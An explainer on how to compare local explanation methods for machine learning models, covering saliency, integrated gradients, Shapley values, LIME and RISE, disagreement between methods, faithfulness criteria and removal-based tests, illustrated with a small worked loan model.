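# How to compare local explanation methods for machine learning models

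## What is a local explanation, and why do the methods need comparing?

A local explanation is an account of why a machine learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, a local explanation might list the applicant's short credit history as the main reason and salary as a much less important one. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) uses the example of a rejected loan to distinguish local explanations from global ones, which describe the patterns a model follows in general. Someone who needs a justification for one decision wants a local explanation, while a scientist, or an auditor looking for bias across thousands of decisions, may want a global one. The two can differ sharply, since a feature that matters for most applicants may have made no difference to this decision.

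Here, a model is a function that takes a list of n features, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns one or more numbers. The features may be columns in a table, pixels in an image or words in a sentence. A classifier returns a number for every class, and an explanation concerns one of these numbers, called the model score, s(x). The score is usually the probability of the predicted class or its logit, the raw value from before the model converts the values for all classes into probabilities. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits because the probability of a class can rise when the logits of other classes fall, even if its own logit stays the same.

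An attribution is a local explanation that gives each feature a number, aᵢ, for its importance to the model's score. A feature's importance to the model may differ from how informative it actually is. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model can ignore an informative feature, and that an overfitted model can rely on an uninformative one. A good attribution reflects what the model uses, so it gives a low number to the ignored feature and a high number to the uninformative one.

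### How the main methods compute their scores

One family of methods works from the slope of the model score. Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear model, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel counts. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given input a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. This gives **saliency**:

aᵢ = |∂s/∂xᵢ|

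The score of a feature is how fast the model score changes when the feature changes slightly. (Some versions keep the sign.) **Gradient times input** multiplies the signed slope by the feature's own value, so that a steep slope counts for nothing on a feature whose value is zero:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂s/∂xᵢ

Both methods look only at the immediate surroundings of the input. **Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, looks further. It needs a reference value for each feature, x′ᵢ, to stand for the feature's absence; papers usually call this the baseline, and for images it is often black. The method moves in a straight line from the reference to the input and adds up the slopes on the way:

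aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The score is the average slope along the line times the feature's change from x′ to x. The scores always add up to s(x) − s(x′), a property called completeness.

Another family never touches gradients. It removes features and watches the model score. Write v(S) for the score when the features in a set S keep their values and all others take their reference values. **Occlusion** goes back to Zeiler and Fergus (2013), who in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* covered portions of an image to see which of them the classifier needed. For a single feature it is

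aᵢ = s(x) − v(all features except i)

which is the drop in the model score when that feature alone goes missing.

**Shapley values** come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. SHAP is a family of methods, from Lundberg and Lee in 2017, for estimating them on model predictions. Features join one at a time, in some order, and each receives the change in score that its arrival causes:

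aᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ over all orders of [v(features before i, and i) − v(features before i)]

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order in which the features can be added. Calculating it exactly for n features takes 2ⁿ evaluations of the value function v. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field's mathematics, describes this as generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. With more features than that, the values have to be estimated by sampling.

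**LIME**, from 2016, makes many altered copies of the input with random features removed, gives each copy a weight π(S) for its closeness to the original, and fits a linear model to the results. Leaving out a penalty that keeps the linear model simple, it chooses the scores that minimise

Σ over sampled sets S of π(S) · [v(S) − a₀ − Σ over i in S of aᵢ]²

The attribution is thus the set of weights in the simple model that best imitates the real one near this input. With one particular choice of π and no penalty, the result is exactly the Shapley values, and the SHAP variant called KernelSHAP works this way. **RISE**, from 2018, skips the fitting. It draws M random sets, each of which keeps any given feature with probability p, and computes

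aᵢ = (1/(M·p)) · Σ of v(S) over those sets S that contain i

so a feature scores highly if the model score tends to be high whenever the feature is visible. **Grad-CAM**, for convolutional image networks, takes the feature maps of the network's last convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, and adds them into a coarse heat map of regions.

### Two attributions for one prediction

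Consider a model with three features:

s(x) = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.4·x₃

The model's score is 1.4 at the input (1, 1, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0, 0). The features x₁ and x₂ are like two guarantors for a loan, either of whom fully satisfies the lender, and x₃ is like a steady job that helps a little.

When occlusion removes x₁, the score stays at 1.4 because x₂ alone still brings the first term to its ceiling of 1. Removing only x₂ also leaves the score unchanged, while removing x₃ lowers it by 0.4. Saliency gives the same numbers. At the input, x₁ + x₂ is 2, well above the ceiling, so a small change in either feature has no effect and both slopes are zero. We call this attribution A = (0, 0, 0.4).

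Shapley values and integrated gradients both give a different attribution, B = (0.5, 0.5, 0.4). For Shapley values, x₁ comes before x₂ in half of all orders and raises the score by 1, which leaves nothing for x₂ to add. The roles are reversed in the other half, so each averages 0.5, and x₃ always adds 0.4. For integrated gradients, the line from reference to input passes through the points (α, α, α), where the first term is min(1, 2α). This term rises until α = 0.5 and is then flat, so the slope for x₁ is 1 over half the line and 0 over the rest, an average of 0.5.

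| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, gradient times input, occlusion (A) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Shapley values, integrated gradients (B) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| LIME, all altered copies weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| LIME, only the nearest copies counting | near 0 | near 0 | 0.4 |
| RISE, each feature kept half the time | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.15 |

The steady job is the most important feature in A and the least important in B. Neither contains an arithmetic error, and LIME can produce either one. If every removed feature multiplies a copy's weight by some w between 0 and 1, an unpenalised fit gives x₁ and x₂ a score of w/(1 + w) each. That score rises from 0 to 0.5 as the neighbourhood widens, and x₃ no longer ranks first once w passes two thirds. The top feature therefore depends on the width of the neighbourhood, a setting that few readers of the explanation would ever see.

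The flat stretch that causes this is a common problem in neural networks called saturation. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate it with a two-input network that behaves like the first term here. They treat the zeros as a failure, because gradients and one-at-a-time removal both miss inputs that clearly produced the output. That judgment is reasonable if the aim is to divide credit for the 1.4. It is less reasonable for an applicant who wants to know whether they would still get the loan after losing one guarantor, since A correctly shows that they would.

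Sundararajan and colleagues hoped to choose between methods using axioms, properties that any attribution ought to have, because no empirical test they could think of could distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from side effects of altering the data. One axiom they favour, completeness, requires the scores to add up to the change in the model score. This excludes A, whose scores add up to 0.4 where the model score rose by 1.4. But more than one method satisfies the axioms. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy completeness, and their agreement on the three-feature model is partly a coincidence. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and reference (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller value, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over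 the other."

### The disagreement problem

Toy functions prove only that disagreement is possible. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, gave the problem its name and measured how often it arises on real data. They first interviewed data scientists about what would make them say that two explanations conflict, and turned the answers into six measures. Four of these compare the top k features of each explanation:

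- Feature agreement is the fraction of the top k that both explanations share.
- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it holds the same position in both.
- Sign agreement counts it only if both give it the same direction, for or against the output.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same direction.

The other two measures apply to any set of features the user cares about. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient between the two orderings, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Attributions A and B have a rank correlation of −1. Their pairwise rank agreement is one third, because x₁ and x₂ are the only pair they put in the same order.

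Krishna and colleagues tested six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, saliency, gradient times input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They used criminal defendants' records with seven features (the COMPAS dataset), German loan applications with twenty features, news articles, and photographs. They increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing. On COMPAS, they ran KernelSHAP over all 128 subsets of the features, which yields exact Shapley values. Sampling noise therefore explains little of what they found.

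On a neural network for COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that the two methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Feature agreement was somewhat better, but a fairly high score was almost guaranteed with k set at 5 out of 7 features, because any two sets of five must share at least three, and random sets would share about 71% on average. Disagreement was stronger on the loan data and stronger again on news text, where rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Rank agreement is a strict measure on a text of about 44 words, where two random orderings would score about 0.02, but the low scores still mean that the methods rarely put the same word in the same place.

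Agreement between specific pairs of methods is more informative than the averages. On tabular data, saliency consistently matched SmoothGrad, and gradient times input consistently matched integrated gradients, but pairs that mixed these two groups disagreed strongly. This pattern is expected from the formulas. Saliency and SmoothGrad measure a slope, while gradient times input and integrated gradients measure a contribution by multiplying a slope by the feature's value or by its distance from the reference. Even in a linear model with weights wᵢ and a zero reference, the first group returns wᵢ and the second returns wᵢxᵢ. A good part of the measured disagreement is a difference between two quantities that are both called "importance".

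On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of each picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of only 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the features may explain the difference, but the experiment used different methods at each size, so it cannot separate the effect of feature size from the effect of method.

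They then asked 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, to look at pairs of conflicting explanations for the COMPAS network and say which they would rely on. Participants saw at least some disagreement in 96% of cases, but the researchers had picked the examples to show various levels of disagreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how common it is. When explanations differed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was offered and gradient times input 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, not the explanation on the screen. Another 32% were that one explanation matched intuition better, and 23% were a habit of using LIME and SHAP for tabular data.

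Intuition is a poor way to choose between conflicting explanations. People tend to favor the explanation that looks most plausible, but a model that has learned something strange should have an explanation that looks strange. A method's reputation is little better, because it applies to the method in general and the conflict concerns one prediction. Of the 19 practitioners who answered, 14 had met such conflicts in their daily work. Seven of the 14 relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflicts, and only two proposed to measure anything. These numbers are small, come from one convenience sample, and date from before 2022, but nothing about them suggests that the practitioners had a reliable procedure they didn't mention.

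Later work separates several sources of disagreement. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) shows that disagreement also arises within a single method, by examining how the scores shift with the way the method alters the input to models that detect floods in satellite radar images. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies models that make the same predictions but receive different attributions, and traces the difference to the type of model. Sarpong and Commey draw the most general conclusion, that two methods with different reference values, or different ways of removing features, compute different quantities, so a conflict between them reflects those choices and not anything about the model. They recommend that an analyst first check that both methods explain the same model score over the same features, then compare the references, then rule out sampling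 error. They count a conflict as real only if it remains after these checks.

Covert and Lee (2022) make this point in *Evaluating XAI*, a University of Washington lecture: "No method is wrong, but some are misaligned with user questions." This is true of A and B, but methods still need comparing. A user with a definite question has to find out which method answers it, and nobody can work through the cases by hand for a network with millions of weights, as they can with three features. Methods also rely on approximations, which may be poor. Any comparison has to be indirect because, as Gevaert and colleagues note, there is no set of perfect scores to check the methods against.

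### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the indirect ways into three levels by who takes part and what they do. Their scheme covers all kinds of interpretability, and later writers have widely applied it to attributions.

At the level Doshi-Velez and Kim call functionally grounded, evaluation involves no people. A researcher computes a metric, such as how far the model's score falls when the features an attribution ranks highest are removed. Such tests are easy to run and repeat. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard these metrics as stand-ins for usefulness to people, and recommend them mainly once experiments with people have validated the stand-in. Another reason to compute them for attributions is to assess faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour. Faithfulness is a fact about the model, so asking people whether they like an explanation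 cannot establish it.

In human-grounded evaluation, ordinary people perform simplified tasks. In the simplest, they must choose between two explanations. Krishna and colleagues gave their participants nearly the same task, and both versions reward whichever explanation looks right. Forward simulation is more demanding. People see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, they must say what change to the input would lead to a different output. Unlike the forced choice, both simulation tasks have right answers.

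In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanation in their real job, such as doctors making diagnoses, and researchers measure whether they do it better. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a demanding baseline, which is the help experts get from explanations written by other people. Such studies are slow and expensive, and busy professionals must agree to take part. Nine years after the proposal, Sarpong and Commey report that most evaluations of attributions still involve no people, and that studies with experts on real tasks remain rare.

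## What does it mean for one explanation to be more faithful than another?

Anyone comparing explanations has to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines as how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will learn to sound like the people who wrote them, but nothing in that training makes its output reflect how the model being explained reaches its predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The judge will believe the explanation and may act on it.

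An unfaithful explanation can be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users trust the highlighted words more than the punctuation, so they make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Better decisions therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful. People's ratings don't either, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. A human list of the correct reasons is also a poor test, because a faithful explanation of a mistaken prediction has to describe what the model used, even if it should have used something else.

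Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness must come in degrees. Every explanation simplifies the model, so a researcher who looks for an input where the two come apart will find one. That is a good reason to ask which of two explanations is more faithful, but the question needs a scale, and in 2020 the field had no agreed one. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests then in use and left their validity open:

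- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful.
- A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons about them similarly, so the explanations should be similar too.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently, so removing the important parts should change the decision.

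The third assumption already fails on the loan model with two guarantors, where removing x₁ matters only if x₂ is missing as well.

### Three choices behind a faithfulness score

The field now has many scales, and they conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, take the large class of tests that compare the model's score at the input, s(x), with its score at altered inputs, s(x′). They write every such test in one form:

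faithfulness of e = 𝒜 over x′ drawn from ν of ℓ(s(x), s(x′))

Here e is the explanation. The distribution ν determines which altered inputs the test uses and how much each counts. The rule ℓ defines a favourable model response, and 𝒜 combines the results into one number, usually an average and sometimes a correlation. The explanation affects this number through ν, for instance when the test removes the features that the explanation ranks highest, or through ℓ, when the explanation's numbers serve as predictions.

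Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published criteria this way, without changing how any of them ranks explanations, and sorted them into three families. In the first, which they call correspondence, attribution values should predict or track changes in the score. In the second, dependence, disturbing the features identified in the explanation should change the score. In the third, retained support and invariance, those features should be enough to keep the score high, or disturbing all the others should leave it unchanged.

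The two attributions from the loan model, A = (0, 0, 0.4) and B = (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), show how much the comparison depends on these choices. We set removed features to zero and break B's tie for first place in favor of x₁.

| Test | A | B | More faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error in predicting the score drop, one feature removed at a time | 0 | 0.17 | A |
| Squared error in predicting the score drop when x₁ and x₂ go together | 1 | 0 | B |
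| Score drop when the top feature goes | 0.4 | 0 | A |
| Score drop when the top two features go | 0.4 | 1 | B |
| Score when only the top feature stays | 0.4 | 1 | B |

The first two rows belong to the same family and differ only in which features are removed, yet they have opposite winners. The third and fourth rows also have opposite winners.

Shanklin and colleagues prove the general point with a four-feature model for which each of three attributions wins a different test. The model's score is 20 at the input, and removing one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The first attribution consists of exactly those numbers, so it best predicts the drops, but keeping only its top two features gives a score of just 1. The second attribution's top two are the second and third features, and keeping only those gives a score of 7, the highest of the three. The third attribution's top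 two are the last two features, and removing those lowers the score the most, to 1.

### Is one of the criteria the right one?

Shanklin and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask in general whether one explanation is more faithful than another. Faithfulness is a form of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate, but an attribution can be read as several different claims. A reader could take (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) as a prediction of what happens when each feature changes, as a ranking, or as a way of picking out the top two. Even a rationale, which is a set of important features without numbers, can mean either that the prediction depends on those features or that they suffice for it. Shanklin and colleagues therefore call the demand for faithfulness incompletely specified, and the explanation's purpose has to determine which reading applies.

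They credit an earlier version of the idea to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. Jacovi and Goldberg studied text classifiers with two parts, a selector that picks out some words and a predictor that receives only those words. The highlighted words are faithful in the usual sense, because they are provably the predictor's only input. But the selector could determine the answer itself and encode it in the positions of the highlights. To test whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to predict the classifier's decision from the positions alone. On film reviews, it was right 69% of the time for one classifier, where chance was 50%. This doesn't prove that the predictor used the encoded answer, but it means readers can't be sure that the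 meaning of the highlighted words determined the outcome.

Criteria for faithfulness might disagree for one of two reasons. They might express different concepts, as rival theories of fairness do. One could count an explanation as faithful only if the model's internal computation uses the features it identifies, while another could require only that removing those features lowers the model's score. Or the criteria might be noisy measurements of a single quantity, like several thermometers in one room, in which case better measurement would reduce the disagreement.

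The thermometer account fits badly. Every number in the table above is exact, but the tests still disagree because they measure different quantities. Shanklin and colleagues have a weaker case against competing concepts. They point out that all eight criteria evaluate an explanation using the model's scores at the input and at altered inputs. But their framework admits only criteria that work this way, so it excludes any test that examines the model's internals. They limit their conclusion to tests based on these scores, and it holds for those tests.

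### What a setting can settle: credit denial notices

If faithfulness can be fully defined only for a particular purpose, a real example should show how much the purpose adds to the definition. Shanklin and colleagues chose the notices that US lenders must send when they deny an application. A notice must give the "principal reasons" for the denial, and the official interpretation of the rule says that these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. The law therefore requires lenders that use machine learning models to give faithful explanations.

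Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed a procedure for writing the notices. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. Shapley values divide the difference in score among the factors, and the notice names those with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, among notices of a given length, the procedure picks exactly those that are most faithful by a particular criterion. This criterion draws groups of factors at random, with the weights that KernelSHAP uses, and resets each group to its reference values. It measures a notice's faithfulness as the correlation, across groups, between the drop in the score and the fraction of the notice's reasons that the group contains.

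One choice hidden in this criterion is the reference profile. The setting favours an applicant who only just qualified, for three reasons:

- The notice has to explain why the lender denied the application instead of approving it.
- One of the regulator's own examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score.
- The notice is meant to teach applicants where they fell short.

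The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published example uses a much stronger profile, with every feature at the favourable 75th percentile. The setting doesn't fully determine which reference to use, since the regulator's other example uses the average over all applicants.

We must also choose how to treat factors that act together, and this choice remains open. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4 when both are present, but neither has an effect alone. A past delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice limited to two reasons would list the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the figure for credit use was a clerical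 error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case, but it would fail in the same way as occlusion does in the example of the two guarantors. When either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, changing only one has no effect, so neither would be blamed. The law doesn't specify how to count joint effects, and its purposes favor different answers. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open, and they don't examine whether the setting justifies the criterion's other two parts, the correlation and the quantities that go into it.

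### Why no method is best everywhere

Explanation methods also differ in the altered inputs they use. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods each fit a linear model to the real one over some neighbourhood of altered inputs and use the linear model's coefficients as the attribution. The methods differ in the neighbourhood and in the loss, which measures how badly the linear model fits.

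| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, with its sign | Vanishingly small random noise added | Slope |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added | Slope |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Random noise added | Score |
| Gradient times input | Whole input scaled by a factor close to 1 | Slope |
| Integrated gradients | Whole input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | Slope |
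| Occlusion | One feature set to zero | Change in score |
| LIME | Random features set to zero, nearer copies weighted more | Score |
| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero, Shapley weights | Score |

Some methods don't fit the scheme, including Grad-CAM and any gradient method that discards the sign.

From this Han and colleagues derive what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let G be the class of simple models that can serve as explanations, and let d be the smallest worst-case error that any member of G can achieve over all possible inputs:

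d = min over g in G of (max over all inputs of the error of g)

However accurate an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. The proof starts from the input where the explanation errs most across the whole space. The new neighbourhood is the straight line from the original input to that point. The worst error on this line is the explanation's worst error overall, which by definition is at least d for every member of G.

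For the loan model, d is at least 0.25. When x₃ is 1, the score is 1.4 with either guarantor alone, 1.4 with both, and 0.4 with neither. The two scores with exactly one guarantor add up to 2.8, while the scores with both and with neither add up to 1.8. For any linear function these two sums are equal, so the sizes of its errors at the four points must total at least 1, and at least one error must be 0.25 or more.

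The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The bad neighbourhood may include an input that nobody will ever care about, and the proof doesn't show that two reasonable neighbourhoods favour different methods. The evidence for that comes from experiments by Han and colleagues. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, explained 100 of its predictions, and disturbed the features that each method ranked lowest. If a method is good, disturbing those features should hardly change the output. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when the features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when the disturbance was random noise. Other models, a credit dataset and tests on the top-ranked features gave consistent results. Each group did best on the kind of disturbance closest to its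 own neighbourhood, so the choice of disturbance largely determines which methods score best.

Han and colleagues offer a rule for choosing a method, which is that if the model being explained is simple enough to belong to G, the explanation should reproduce it. On a linear model with continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights wᵢ and pass. The other five return wᵢxᵢ and fail, although dropping the multiplication by the input fixes integrated gradients and gradient times input. Methods that switch features on and off have a more serious problem with continuous data, because they can miss a feature's effect entirely. For example, if the model computes sin(wᵢxᵢ) and wᵢxᵢ is a multiple of π, the output is zero whether the feature is on or off. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the noise-based methods for continuous features, and LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion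 for features that are either on or off. They find none of the eight methods suitable for features with several discrete values. Within each group, the user still has to pick the neighbourhood that suits the question.

This rule helps a user who wants to know how the score responds to changes. It is less neutral than it looks, because it treats wᵢ as the right answer for a linear model. In the terms of Shanklin and colleagues, using the rule means assuming in advance what the attribution claims. An applicant who asks how much their salary contributed to the decision wants wᵢxᵢ, and the methods that fail the rule are the correct ones for that question.

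### When a faithful explanation is uninformative

A reader usually wants an explanation to help them infer how the model behaves on other inputs. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask when this is possible. They assume the reader already knows a class of functions that the model belongs to, such as decision trees. The prediction rules out every function in the class that gives a different output on this input, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if, with positive probability over a random sample of other inputs, the functions left after the explanation can produce fewer patterns of predictions on that sample than those left after the prediction alone.

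By this definition most common explanations are uninformative unless the reader knows that the model is simple.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is | Informative if the reader also knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A smooth function, even with a limit on its slope | A limit on how fast the slope can change |
| Shapley values | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the depth |
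| Anchor: a rule under which the prediction usually holds | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the depth, or that the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual: an input with a different outcome | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the depth, or that no closer input has a different outcome |

The proof for gradients starts with any smooth function that agrees with the model's prediction on this input, and any finite sample of other inputs. A small enough ball around the input contains no sample point, and the function can be bent inside that ball until its slope at the input matches the explanation. Its predictions on the sample stay the same, so the explanation doesn't rule out any pattern of predictions. Even for a linear model, gradients stop being informative once the function class allows tiny wiggles on top of it. A similar argument works for Shapley values, because a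 deep enough tree can fit the sample in leaves so small that the Shapley values stay the same. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the result holds for any finite number of them.

The theorems cover tabular data and exactly computed explanations, and for Shapley values they assume that the data can fall anywhere in the input space. They also apply to a reader who wants certainty. Someone who only thinks sudden wiggles are unlikely could still learn something from a gradient, but Günther and colleagues leave that kind of reasoning to future work. They accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for debugging or exploring data, but object to relying on them where people need guarantees. Ulrike von Luxburg, a senior researcher on the paper, is due to make that case about the European AI Act in a December talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026).

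The theorems are about what the reader knows, which is slightly different from the claim in that talk's title that informative explanations "only exist for simple functions." A complicated model can have an informative gradient if the reader also learns that the slope is stable near the input. An explanation can also be perfectly faithful but carry no information, as in Günther and colleagues' example of an "explanation" that just repeats the prediction.

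An evaluator who can query the model can rank explanations by faithfulness, but a reader who has only the top-ranked explanation may still be unable to draw conclusions from it. An applicant who learns that the slope for one guarantor is zero cannot safely infer that losing a little of that guarantor's support would be harmless, because the score could drop sharply just beyond the current value. If the lender also guarantees that the slope changes at a rate of at most β, the applicant can conclude that a change of size δ in that feature will move the score by no more than βδ²/2.

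## How do removal tests score an explanation?

A removal test checks an attribution by changing some features of the input, usually to a reference value, and seeing whether the model's score changes as the attribution implies. Anyone who can query the model can run one. There are two types. A ranking test uses only the order of the features, assuming that removing the top ones should lower the score most. A magnitude test also uses the attribution values to predict how far the score will fall.

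The worked example throughout is the loan model with two guarantors, x₁ and x₂, and a steady job, x₃. Occlusion gave it the attribution A = (0, 0, 0.4), and Shapley values gave it B = (0.5, 0.5, 0.4). Removing a feature again means setting it to zero. When x₁ and x₂ tie, x₁ goes first, so from most to least important the features rank x₃, x₁, x₂ under A and x₁, x₂, x₃ under B.

### Flipping pixels in order of importance

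Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced an attribution method called LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP passes the model's score back through the network one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it, so that the total stays the same. To test the resulting heat maps, they took images whose pixels were either on or off and flipped the pixels one by one, starting with the most relevant. If the heat map is good, the score should drop sharply within the first flips.

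Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, adapted the test to colour photographs:

1. Divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank the squares by the heat map.
2. Fill the top square with random values and record the model's score.
3. Do the same to the next square, leaving the earlier ones altered, and continue for L steps.
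4. Average the drops in the score.

Let N be the set of all features and Tₖ the k features that the explanation ranks highest. As before, v(S) is the score when only the features in S keep their values. The result is called the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ from k = 0 to L of [s(x) − v(N∖Tₖ)]

A higher area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is better. Samek and colleagues compared layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with saliency and with deconvolution, which runs a convolutional network's operations roughly in reverse. They used 5,040 images from each of three datasets and altered 100 squares in each image, or 15.7% of its area. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, and deconvolution came second. On one dataset, saliency did worse than a random ordering of the squares.

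The test stopped at 15.7% of the image, so it did not measure how each heat map ordered the rest. The stopping point can change which explanation scores higher. On the loan model, A has the higher AOPC after one step (0.2 against 0), but B does after two (0.33 against 0.27).

AOPC also ignores the size of the attribution values, but their signs matter. Suppose a model's score is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ and every feature is 1. The signed attribution (3, −2, 1) ranks x₂ last, which gives an AOPC of 2.25 over the full curve. If a method drops the signs and returns (3, 2, 1), x₂ is removed second. Removing it raises the model's score, and the AOPC falls to 1.5. The saliency maps in the experiment had no signs, which may explain part of their poor result.

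### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed a pair of tests that are now in wide use for images. In the deletion test, the evaluator removes pixels from the most important to the least and plots the model's score against the fraction removed. The result is the area under this curve, and lower is better. The insertion test starts from an emptied image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a higher area is better. With one feature per step and n features, the trapezoid rule gives

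deletion area = (1/n) · Σ from k = 0 to n − 1 of [v(N∖Tₖ) + v(N∖Tₖ₊₁)]/2

insertion area = (1/n) · Σ from k = 0 to n − 1 of [v(Tₖ) + v(Tₖ₊₁)]/2

For the loan model, the curves are as follows.

| Steps taken | Deletion, A | Deletion, B | Insertion, A | Insertion, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
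| Area | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

B scores better overall on both tests, but A is ahead after the first deletion, because removing the job lowers the model's output and removing one guarantor does not. A is also ahead after the second insertion.

No order of these three features is best on both tests. The best order for insertion is x₁, x₃, x₂, with an area of 1.03, because it adds one guarantor, then the job, and then the redundant guarantor. That order is the worst for deletion, also with an area of 1.03, because it keeps a guarantor until the final step. When two features can substitute for each other, a good deletion order has both near the top, while a good insertion order has only one there.

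Petsiuk and colleagues filled in missing pixels differently in their insertion and deletion tests. They started insertion from a blurred image, because a patch of photograph on a plain canvas can create false evidence. An oval patch, for example, may look like a balloon. They replaced deleted pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. The choice of filling is therefore part of the test. Some later tests also retrain the model on the altered images.

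In an experiment on ImageNet photographs, the deletion and insertion tests ranked four methods in the same order on both networks tested. RISE came first, followed by LIME, Grad-CAM and sliding-window occlusion. On ResNet-50, the area under the deletion curve ranged from 0.108 for RISE to 0.142 for occlusion, and the area under the insertion curve ranged from 0.727 for RISE to 0.662 for occlusion.

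Other comparisons found less agreement. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that RISE does especially well on insertion, while the method it introduces, HSIC, leads on deletion. It attributes this to insertion favouring spread-out heat maps, which bring in secondary evidence early, and deletion favouring sharp ones. The paper recommends deletion because it starts from the real image, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary blank one. But if both tests use the same blank image, both full curves run between that image and the real one. The argument therefore depends on the early steps counting most, and *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports that they do in both tests.

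Some researchers stop the curves early, which gives the first steps still more weight. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), a paper on training models to do well on both tests, mentions studies that used only 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels.

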